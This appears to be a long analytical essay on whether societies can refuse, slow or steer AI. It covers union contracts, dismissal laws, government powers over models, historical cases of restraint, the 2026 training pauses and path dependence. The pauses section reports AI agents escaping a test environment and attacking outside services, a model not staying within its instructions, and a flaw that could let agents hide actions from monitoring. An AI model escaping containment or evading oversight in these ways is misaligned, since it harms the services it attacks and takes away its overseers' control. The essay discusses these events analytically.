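The agreement that followed runs from May 2026 to May 2030. The WGA's summary describes it as keeping all of the 2023 protections and adding one on training. If a company licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system, it must notify the union in writing, and the union can ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. Infobae's *Los guionistas de Hollywood ratificaron el contrato de cuatro años* (2026) points out that the studios made no commitment to pay. Writers can therefore refuse to work with AI, but the new clause gives them no veto over a studio that sells their scripts to an AI company. (The union maintains that it can still argue that such training is illegal.)

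The writers' union and the studios reached a deal about three weeks after talks began, according to the Associated Press's *Screenwriters overwhelmingly approve a 4-year contract with Hollywood studios* (2026). TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* reported that 90.4% of the 4,738 members who voted approved it. Much of the bargaining was about the union's health fund, which was losing money partly because the industry had less work. It is hard to say whether the writers could have won more on AI if the fund had not been losing money.

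An agreement like this avoids the problem of the lone insurer that keeps its human staff and loses customers. It binds all the major studios, so none of them falls behind the others by respecting a writer's refusal. But it doesn't bind a film-maker outside the agreement who writes everything with AI. Its strength also depends on the threat of another strike, and that threat will be weaker in 2030 if studios can manage without writers by then, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect. A union can also face these demands as an employer. The guild's western branch faced a strike by its own staff in early 2026, and their demands included protection from AI.

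A collective agreement can waive SB 947 if it does so explicitly, covers pay and working conditions, and provides protection from algorithmic management. A strong union could trade this waiver for something better than the act, such as a real appeal, but a weak one might give up the act's protections for very little.

### Authority over the models themselves

Governments also claim authority over whether anyone can use a model. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order its developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the Commission about its developer. Members of the public have much less power over the developer, so most depend on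 the Commission to act.

China also regulates the relationship between people and AI that behaves like a companion. Its internet regulator's December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI services would have required providers to let users leave easily and to have a human take over when someone talked of suicide. These rights would protect users from an AI's persuasion, and they could matter a lot if people become as attached to AI companions as Jedlička expects.

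In the United States, President Trump signed an order on assessing advanced models on 2 June 2026. According to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, officials develop a classified test of how well models can hack, and the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government early access to these models. The scheme is voluntary and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence, so on paper a developer could refuse.

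Eleven days later, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Anthropic was disabling two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the government had imposed export controls on them. Export controls normally restrict only what foreigners can get, but Anthropic turned the models off for all its customers. *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) reported that by the end of the month the White House was also seeking limits on OpenAI's models, and that criticism was growing.

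Government officials had far more power than their newest rules, the order of 2 June, suggested. The order said that developers could decline to take part, but export law already gave officials a way to cut off a product. In the mammography experiment, by contrast, the people with the final say hardly used it.

A government can create a right to refuse AI much more easily than a right to have it. Social Europe concluded that Washington can cut off Europe's access to advanced AI with a single decision. The Commission can use its new powers to order an American company to take a model off the European market, but not to make the company supply one that the US government has forbidden it to export.

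### Escaping a rule and weakening it

All these rules change how likely some outcomes are while the technology stays the same, and the reply to the determinist depends on showing this. But the rules have this effect only while people can't easily avoid them and governments keep them in force.

How easily an employer can avoid a rule depends on the work. A company could move a call centre from California to Nevada, but a hospital in Los Angeles has to stay near its patients. Some employers may not need to move. SB 947 protects employees, but ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* notes that protections for gig workers were dropped from the bill, so a delivery company whose couriers are properly classified as contractors could still let software dismiss them. The EU's rules are harder to avoid because they apply to any model on the European market, wherever its developer is. A developer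 can still keep a model out of that market, as Meta did with some new models in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation.

Some employers may break the rule. The civil penalty under SB 947 is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes $200 worth of a manager's time, an employer that cares only about money will skip it unless the chance of paying the penalty is above 40%. Courts can add legal fees and punitive damages, which makes skipping the review riskier, but they can do so only if somebody brings a case.

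Governments can also repeal or weaken a rule because they fear falling behind. Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI less than 15 months after it was issued, and Trump's own order nearly failed for a similar reason. He had planned to sign a draft in May but cancelled at the last moment, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against it overnight. Geo News' *Trump's AI oversight executive order explained* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that America was leading China and he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead". The draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before the developer released it to other trusted partners. The signed version cut this to 30 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), though some in the industry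 had wanted 14.

This is mixed evidence for the claim that competition decides the outcome. Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that develop AI, so they had reasons to oppose the draft even without a Chinese rival. The pressure shortened the review period but did not prevent the order. Within two weeks, the same administration, citing national security, took two leading American models away from paying customers. Fear of other countries can lead a government to loosen or tighten its control over AI companies.

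### Open to whom?

An outcome can depend entirely on human choice and still be out of the public's hands. The committee vote in *AI 2027* could go either way, but only ten people take part in it. Real decisions about AI in 2026 also differed a lot in how many people could influence them:

| Decision | Who made it | Who else could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| California's dismissal law | The legislature and the governor | Unions, by negotiating a waiver with an employer |
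| The screenwriters' agreement | The studios, and union members by vote | Individual writers, who can decline to use AI |
| The June order on assessing models | The President | Developers, who can decline to take part |
| Export controls on Anthropic's models | US officials | None of the customers |

The technology's capabilities didn't determine any of these decisions. But a Californian who disliked the first could vote against her legislator, while a German company that relied on Fable 5 had nobody to vote against. Critics who accuse scenarios of determinism often want the public to have more control, and showing that officials or executives have a choice doesn't give the public that control.

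Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, describes a smaller version of the same problem. She could choose which stories to read on a screen but had very little influence over who decided which stories appeared there. She proposes that before a school board or public agency signs an AI contract, it should publish what data the system needs, who can use the data and who can suspend the system. The people affected would have time to ask questions, and the agency would have to explain which of their concerns had changed the contract. (Daly is developing decentralised digital infrastructure, so she has an interest in loosening the hold of large providers.)

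Her proposal would cost little, and its last requirement would make it harder to ignore the results of a consultation. It still wouldn't let parents or patients reject a contract. A veto wouldn't always lead to better decisions either, since people can vote down a useful tool because of a frightening news story. Supporters of public control would need a separate argument to show that the public will decide well.

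Legislation also takes time. California's legislature passed its first No Robo Bosses bill in September 2025, and the version that became law takes effect 22 months later, in July 2027. By contrast, Anthropic's customers lost two models within days of a government order. If AI develops quickly, executives and officials will probably make more of the important decisions, because they are usually the ones who can decide quickly. Legislators can reduce the delay by giving a regulator standing powers in advance, as the EU has done, but voters then have less direct influence over each decision.

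## Whether societies can slow or refuse a technology

A law can stop an employer from letting software dismiss people while AI itself keeps improving at the same speed. Slowing AI down, or deciding not to build some of it, takes a different kind of decision. Restraint here means deliberately developing or using a technology less, or later, than one could. It takes several forms:

- Refusal means giving up a technology with no plan to return to it, as Germany did with nuclear power.
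- Delay means postponing a step that people still intend to take.
- A limit on use allows the technology but forbids some applications. In 1973 American regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land, though not over the sea.
- A choice between designs replaces one version with another. In 1969 France dropped its own gas-cooled nuclear reactors in favour of an American design cooled by water.

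In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas defines restraint more narrowly, as a decision to withhold indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. By his definition, a company that stops training for two weeks has caused a delay but has not shown restraint.

Barnett and colleagues already accept that people can delay a technology, so another example of delay is not evidence against their position on determinism, but a lasting refusal of a very useful technology would be.

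### Five things people held back from

Past cases can be compared by asking how large an advantage people gave up, whether they could see what their rivals were doing, who organised the restraint, and whether it lasted.

| Case | Advantage given up | Could rivals be observed? | Who organised it | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German nuclear power | Moderate | Yes | Protesters, the Green party, parliament | Yes, with one short reversal |
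| Genetically modified crops in the EU | Moderate | Yes | National governments, under pressure from consumers | Mostly |
| The American supersonic airliner | Seemed large, proved small | Yes | Congress and environmental groups | Yes |
| Human reproductive cloning | Small | Partly | Scientists and legislatures | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Biological weapons | Small for nuclear powers | Hardly | President Nixon, then a treaty | Not in the Soviet Union |

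France and Germany had much the same nuclear technology and made opposite choices. After the oil crisis of 1973, the French government ordered dozens of reactors, which now supply about two thirds of the country's electricity. Germany passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, reversed that decision within months after the Fukushima accident in Japan, and closed eight of the 17 reactors in 2011. The last three shut in April 2023. The phase-out increased pollution from coal and probably raised electricity prices, but Germany still has a larger economy than France. By the test in the opening section, the technology did not determine whether a rich country would run on nuclear power.

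French politicians also tried a milder restraint, and it failed. In 2015 parliament voted to cut nuclear power's share of electricity to 50% by 2025, but it later moved the date to 2035 and in 2023 dropped the target.

Europe has limited its use of genetically modified crops without rejecting them entirely. American farmers began planting them widely in 1996, and over 90% of the maize, soybeans and cotton they grow is now genetically modified. European governments blocked new approvals from the late 1990s until 2004. Since 2015 each EU country has been able to ban cultivation on its territory, and more than half have done so. But European livestock eat large amounts of imported soya, most of it genetically modified, so European farmers still get part of the benefit from crops grown elsewhere. The restrictions may be weakening, since EU negotiators agreed in December 2025 to loosen the rules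 for many gene-edited plants.

The United States gave up its supersonic airliner while rivals were visibly ahead. The Soviet Tu-144 and the British-French Concorde were already flying when Congress stopped funding Boeing's version in March 1971, and airlines had reserved more than 100 of the Boeing planes. Opponents objected to the noise and the cost, and some scientists feared damage to the ozone layer. Concorde later failed commercially, and only the British and French national airlines bought it. A determinist can rightly say that the Americans gave up nothing of value, but few people in Congress could have been sure of that when they voted.

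Barnett and colleagues point out that human cloning would bring nobody a quick profit or a military advantage. Scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996 and Chinese researchers reported cloned monkeys in 2018, so the obstacle is no longer purely technical. Dozens of countries ban reproductive cloning, though the United States has no federal ban. This kind of restraint can be easy to break. In a related case in 2018, He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth, which most of his field regarded as off limits. A Chinese court sent him to prison, but only after the girls were born.

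Biological weapons are the most worrying precedent. Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and a treaty banning such weapons took effect in 1975. The United States gave up little, since it had nuclear weapons and didn't want poorer countries to acquire a cheap alternative. The Soviet Union signed the treaty, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Boris Yeltsin admitted only in 1992 that the military was responsible. Inspectors had no right under the treaty to visit a suspected laboratory. Defectors have said that Soviet officials assumed the Americans were cheating too.

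None of these five cases combined a large advantage with rivals nobody could monitor. AI may well combine them. The successes are therefore weaker evidence about AI than the Soviet failure is, though restraint may still be possible.

### The gun Japan never gave up

The story that Tokugawa Japan gave up firearms, the best-known example of refusal, is largely wrong. The American writer Noel Perrin popularized it in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), partly as a hopeful lesson for the nuclear age. Dafoe relies on it, and Verfassungsblog lists a 250-year firearms ban among its cases.

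Historians of Japan have objected that the shoguns never banned guns. The shoguns licensed gunsmiths and restricted who could own a weapon, and regional lords kept guns in their armouries. The historian David Howell describes villagers using large numbers of guns to scare wild animals away from crops. In 1687 the shogun Tsunayoshi ordered officials to register village guns, which is further evidence that the country had not given them up. Makers did sell fewer guns after the early seventeenth century, but probably mainly because lords no longer fought one another and had little need for new weapons.

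So Japan limited the use of guns and stopped improving them, but it never refused them altogether. Its gunsmiths were still making old-fashioned matchlocks when Perry's ships arrived in 1853, which illustrates how a country can fall behind. The case shouldn't count as evidence that a government can suppress a decisive weapon for two centuries.

### What a collection of cases can show

Maas gives many other examples. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, which would have spread "death dust". Edward Teller's proposed bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Governments started or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. These abandoned programmes are the best example, because nuclear weapons give a country a large advantage. But some of those countries had a partial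 substitute for the weapons. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under pressure from the United States, which also helped to protect them.

He argues that people underestimate how often restraint happens, partly because they remember the weapons that armies built better than the ones that nobody built. People who come across an abandoned project also tend to assume that it would never have worked. He thinks the record of restraint, though imperfect, is better than people at the time often expected.

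It is just as easy to see deliberate restraint where there was none. Many of Maas's cases involve no decision to hold back from something dangerous. Weavers worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, because nobody saw the opportunity. Investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas also suggests that American drivers abandoned electric cars in the early twentieth century because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but petrol cars could also go much further before refuelling. He accepts that motives are hard to establish, and he finds genuine concern about risks, treaties or public opinion behind only a few cases. He also says that many of his roughly 160 candidates need much more investigation.

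Even a complete list of the technologies people held back from couldn't show how often restraint succeeds, because it would leave out the technologies they built. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people seriously considered 1,000 technologies. They held back from 150 of the 900 that offered a small advantage and from ten of the 100 that offered a large one. The complete list would have 160 entries, and about 94% of them would be technologies that offered only a small advantage. If people had never refused a large advantage, the list would have 150 entries and look almost the same. To learn anything about AI from the list, a researcher would also need to know about the 90 technologies that offered a large advantage and that people built.

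Counting only gunpowder, printing and nuclear weapons is the opposite mistake. In *No True Scotland*, Maas warns against choosing historical evidence so that a theory can't be refuted, and the warning applies to both sides.

His account of what made restraint easier is more useful than the length of his list. Governments and firms have tended to give up a technology when it needed long development with nothing profitable to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 he judged that these conditions were absent or weaker for AI. That is still true of the first two, since AI companies sell each model while they build the next, and several of them are close competitors.

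### From a dropped pledge to a shared slogan

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This fits the argument from competition, since a promise to stop puts a company at a disadvantage when its rivals don't make the same promise.

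In July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The same month, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI then stopped some of its training for two weeks. The pause was longer for its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

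OpenAI paused its largest training run only partly because of the incident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Smaller training runs continued, partly to test the safeguards. OpenAI wrote that stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It restarted the largest run on 28 August. At the end of that month, Anthropic announced that it had also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

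In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026), Siegler, a technology writer, compared the moment to a motor race under a caution flag, when all the drivers slow down and nobody may overtake. He acknowledged that the comparison was flawed because the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for limits on the pace of AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and he feared that within 6–12 months a group of agents like those at OpenAI could take over much of the internet. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic immediately committed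 to the first step.

He also said he hadn't supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act for long on their own, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling dangerous systems. Now, he wrote, "an extra year or two" of work could greatly reduce the danger. This is a good reason to delay later rather than earlier. The drawback of waiting is that by 2026 the companies had far more money and customers to lose by stopping.

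Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". But a few days later Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, though he mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. President Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president.

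On 20 September a configuration error gave another OpenAI model limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. Reuters then relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its instructions in internal tests. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, unenforceable in court, that calls for internal controls, outside auditors and a committee of each company's board.

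### What happened to the pauses

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before restarting.

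OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, so the public waited twice as long as the pause had lasted to hear that it was over. The day before, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

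Anthropic went further in November and postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous collection of data, for its next major model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the delay would last at least six weeks and that no security incident had caused it. The company wanted to protect the model better against theft and control its behaviour more reliably. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), it moved dozens of engineers from improving models to safety and security work, and over 100 more employees would follow. Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time.

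Amodei outlined a possible law in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit evaluators. It would also limit how quickly AI could help to build better AI and the most advanced models could improve. He still called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

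Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered within hours. They proposed a cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and companies could raise the cap as safety methods improved. A Chinese-language account, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, explains that OpenAI would measure intelligence by how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that laboratories calculate this differently, which makes rivals hard to compare by this measure. OpenAI didn't say what governments should do or what would happen to a company that exceeded the cap.

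Governments offered less than the companies did. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, Trump told leaders at a summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). The next day his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would limit one use of AI without slowing its development. It would also be very hard to verify, because outsiders can't see whether an officer considered a target or simply approved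 it.

### The size of the crowd

The public had only a small part in this. About two dozen people protested outside a technology conference in San Francisco on 17 September (Torrez, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, 2026). In October activists gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters as part of a nationwide protest (KQED, *Freeze AI Now*, 2026). About 150 people came to the same building on 14 November, a day for which the organisers had announced rallies in some 20 cities worldwide. They wanted the United States and China to sign a treaty banning superintelligence. One of them, a former software engineer, explained in Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»* that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI takes the lead, and if only the United States does, China takes it.

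A week later hundreds marched to Downing Street in London. A similar march in February had drawn just over 300, according to News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026), so the summer's incidents don't seem to have produced a mass movement there. Some of the marchers wanted an immediate halt to the training of larger systems until it could be done safely, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. By comparison, well over 100,000 Germans marched against nuclear power on a single day in March 2011, and their parliament included a party that had opposed it for decades.

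Nothing here resembles the social singularity that Jedlička describes. In explaining their pauses, the companies cited security failures and dangerous capabilities and did not mention demonstrators. Small protests can still grow, though, and politicians may respond to opinion polls as much as to crowds.

### Weeks or years

One reading of 2026 is that people can change the pace of AI when they decide to. Executives stopped training runs that their companies had planned and could afford, and not all of OpenAI's rivals treated its trouble as a chance to race ahead. Anthropic postponed a major model without waiting for a competitor to do so. Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is hard to reconcile with the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to hold back.

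On a sceptical reading, the companies gave up very little. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from a software engineer's newsletter called Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or can check the new one. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month to investors in October, before its shares began trading. It also kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay and two days after OpenAI's pause began. The newsletter accepts that Anthropic did move something, since a false statement to investors would carry legal risk.

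Both readings can be right. The delays show that the pace can change by weeks, but they were too short to show that anyone could hold back for as long as the danger might require. In September Amodei wanted an extra year or two, and six weeks is between 6% and 12% of that.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks that making superintelligence safe with high confidence will take many years of slowdown, and that even two years would fall well short. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would restart development, but as slowly as the United States could manage without losing. He and Amodei disagree mostly about how hard the safety problem is. If a year of extra work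 would solve it, American companies might be able to delay that long on their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good work will make AI turn out well.

The length of a delay also matters for the proposed limits on using AI to improve AI. Anthropic has adopted an experimental rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait about 60–90 days at first. Suppose a company finishes such a model every 90 days. With a 14-day wait, its researchers could use their newest model 84% of the time. With a 60-day wait, they could use it a third of the time, and with a 90-day wait they would always be one model behind. The voluntary rule would therefore be a mild inconvenience, but a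 90-day wait would change how the company works. Even then, researchers could keep using the previous model, so progress would slow but not stop.

A company that wants a longer delay faces two obstacles that governments could remove. The first is that its rivals can't see whether it has stopped, the same problem that made the Biological Weapons Convention so weak. Evaluators embedded in the companies would help if they could report their findings to other companies and the public. The second obstacle is competition law, because an agreement among rivals to produce less can look like a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

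The decisions of 2026 were also easy to undo. A company that pauses on its own authority can restart on its own authority, as OpenAI did, whereas a German government that wanted to keep its reactors had to change a law. When Russia cut off gas supplies in 2022, Germany kept its last three reactors running, but only for three and a half months past their closing date. No AI pause has yet survived a shock that made pausing as expensive. Anthropic's pause could face a small test in January 2027. Amodei has promised to postpone training again if the security work isn't ready, but the company now has public shareholders who may want training to start.

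## How infrastructure makes early choices hard to reverse

A company can restart a paused training run within days, but its data centres and power supplies last much longer, and decisions about them can limit people's choices years later. Economists call it path dependence when later options depend on earlier events, including small or accidental ones. In extreme cases this leads to lock-in, where an earlier choice has become so costly to change that people are unlikely to do it.

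Path dependence poses a problem for both sides of the argument about determinism. If an accident could have led to a different outcome, the technology didn't determine it. But people who come later may have very little choice left.

### The width of a coal cart

On more than half of the world's railway routes, the rails are 4 feet 8½ inches apart. In *Path Dependence*, the economic historian Puffert traces this gauge to horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle, where the engineer George Stephenson gained his early experience. Stephenson kept the gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, although his rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. The line opened in 1830 and became a model for many others. Most engineers since then have favoured a wider gauge, so better performance can't explain the success of Stephenson's.

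Nothing from those first railways is still in service, so the gauge has outlasted all the equipment that originally required it. Puffert explains that wheels have to fit the track, and a railway almost never replaces all its track and trains at once, so each new part has to match the old ones. Railways also save money by using the same gauge as their neighbours, because trains can then run straight through.

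Other gauges spread for reasons that soon disappeared. From the late 1830s, locomotive builders struggled to fit more powerful engines on Stephenson's gauge, so engineers in several regions chose a broader one. Better engine designs removed much of the broader gauge's advantage within a few years, but by then the track had already been laid. North America had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s, and Australia still has three. Puffert blames poor foresight more than the market, since many early builders wanted only to serve their own region and didn't expect long-distance traffic.

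Some of these choices were reversible. In 1886, railways in the American South moved one rail inwards by three inches along more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days. They could do this because they agreed on a date and the change was small. Spain hasn't converted its broad-gauge network, which would have cost about $5 billion by the estimate Puffert gives. Since 1992 it has partly worked around this by building high-speed lines to the standard gauge alongside the old network.

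Jedlička uses railway gauges to argue that single political events can steer a whole industry, citing Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 and the Union's victory in the American Civil War. Both probably mattered less than he says, since the Great Western Railway kept its broad gauge until 1892 and the southern American lines converted 21 years after the war ended. The British act mainly governed new lines, and it is much easier to set a rule for new track than for track already in use.

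### Three red balls

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist Arthur (1983) studied technologies with increasing returns, which become more attractive as more people use them. This can happen because users gain from being compatible with one another, or because manufacturers learn from experience how to improve the product.

The simplest model of this is an urn with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first three draws are red, the urn holds four red balls and one blue, and the expected final share of red is 80%, although it started at 50%.

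The expected final share always equals the current share. If *r* of the *n* balls are red, the expected share after the next draw is

(*r*/*n*) × (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1) + (1 − *r*/*n*) × *r*/(*n* + 1) = *r*/*n*.

The first three draws are all red one time in four (1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4). After that, blue has only a one-in-16 chance of ending up with more than half of the urn.

An extra blue ball also matters less the later someone adds it. Before the first draw, it lowers red's expected share from 50% to 33%. Once the urn holds 80 red balls and 20 blue ones, it lowers red's share from 80% to 79.2%.

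The urn normally ends up with a mixture of colours, but in Arthur's model one technology takes the whole market. Puffert gives a version with numbers. Half of the customers prefer technology A, which is initially worth 10 to them, while B is worth 8. The other half have the opposite tastes. Each earlier user adds 0.1 to the value of the technology they chose. Once A leads by more than 20 users, even people who would otherwise prefer B choose A, so B never gets another customer. If customers arrive in random order, it takes 441 choices on average for one technology to gain such a lead, and A and B are equally likely to win.

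Changing the result gets more expensive over time. A subsidy of just over 0.5 per person would bring B's natural customers back when A leads by 25 users, but it would have to exceed 8 when A leads by 100. Arthur warned that governments face a "razor-edge" because a small subsidy doesn't help the technology that has fallen behind, while a large one can drive out the leader.

A worse technology can win too. Suppose technology A is initially worth 10 to each user and B only 4, but each additional user adds 0.1 to A's value and 0.3 to B's. With equal numbers of users, B would be better than A once each had more than 30. But every newcomer chooses A because it is better today, so B never gains users.

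### What QWERTY cost

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that this happens much in practice, because an owner of B could sell it below cost until it caught on and then raise the price. That argument is good if B has an owner who can foresee how good it will become. But nobody owned the wider railway gauges, and few people foresaw how much compatibility would matter.

The main dispute has been about typewriters. Paul David, the historian of factory electrification, argued that the QWERTY keyboard won largely because typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on it first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because they could hire trained typists, and more people learned QWERTY to get those jobs. In David's account, this shut out the Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s, which was easier to type on.

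In 1983, Arthur repeated a report that typists were 35% faster on a Dvorak keyboard. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiments behind David's similar claims were dubious, and they cited studies that put the advantage at 2–6% at most. They also suggested that other manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but they gave no evidence that any did so while QWERTY was becoming dominant. Puffert cites the ergonomics expert Donald Norman's estimate that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives.

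Puffert studies path dependence, so he isn't neutral, but he accepts Liebowitz and Margolis's conclusion that retraining everyone would cost more than it gained. That conclusion is compatible with David's account of how QWERTY won, because an accident can decide which keyboard people use even if the loss is too small to be worth correcting. Anyone can now switch to Dvorak for free in a computer's settings, but few people do, so the effort of learning a new layout seems to be enough to preserve QWERTY even when the hardware is no obstacle.

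### Momentum

Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains what Hughes called technological momentum. When a system is young, people can shape it fairly easily. As it grows, engineers specialise in it, manufacturers make its parts and banks lend money against it. They then have reasons, as customers do, to keep it much as it is.

Electricity in London shows both stages. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) reports that in the early twentieth century greater London had 65 electricity suppliers using ten different frequencies, while Chicago had a single system with a few large power stations. The difference came from laws Parliament had passed since 1882, not from worse engineers or equipment. The laws kept suppliers within local government boundaries, some of which dated from medieval parishes. Parliament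 wanted councils to keep the power to regulate or buy electricity systems, and they couldn't do either if a system spread beyond their territory.

The technology therefore didn't determine how London got its electricity. But by the time engineers were complaining about the cost, many companies and councils had built power stations that suited the old rules. The test in the opening section counts only feasible institutions, and building infrastructure can make some of them infeasible. So determinism could be false of a technology when it is new and nearly true of it forty years later.

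Momentum can also depend on laws that a government can change. Well into the twentieth century, British railways carried coal in small, antiquated wagons, most of which belonged to coal mines and other private owners. The law required the railways to carry these wagons at set rates or compensate the owners. Puffert cites estimates by the historian Peter Scott that larger wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56%. Another historian put the gain much lower, partly by assuming that the law and ownership stayed the same. The small wagons lasted until the government nationalised coal and the railways after the Second World War, and the railways then replaced them quickly.

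### When the better option comes back

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe says that claims of path dependence in technology are "probably overstated". One such claim is that electric cars or solar power could have succeeded much earlier with more investment. He thinks one path usually had far better costs and benefits, so societies would probably have taken it anyway. Competition can speed this up, as when war made Britain's local power stations too expensive to keep.

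Whether he is right in a particular case depends on how much better the losing option is. Suppose that red has won the first three draws from the urn, but blue is the better technology, so each blue draw adds *a* blue balls instead of one. If the draws follow their average course, blue catches up when the urn holds about

4^(*a*/(*a* − 1))

balls of each colour. If each blue draw adds two balls, this happens at 16 of each. If it adds 1.1 (allowing fractions of a ball), it happens at about four million. A technology that is twice as good can therefore overcome a bad start quickly, but one that is 10% better may take longer than anybody will wait. Dafoe's view fits steam engines and national grids better than it fits keyboards.

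Competition can also cause lock-in. The economist Robin Cowan, whose work Puffert summarises, argues that the most common type of nuclear reactor became dominant because it was ready first. Engineers had developed it for submarines, and the American government rushed it into civilian use during the Cold War to show that nuclear technology had peaceful uses. Cowan thinks other designs might have been better with the same amount of development, but this is hard to check because none of them received it. A race between AI companies or governments could have the same effect, since it rewards whatever works soonest.

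### AI's sites, power and chips

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported after the first-quarter results. That was 77% more than in 2025, and Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. Some of the money pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. How far the rest limits later choices depends on what it buys:

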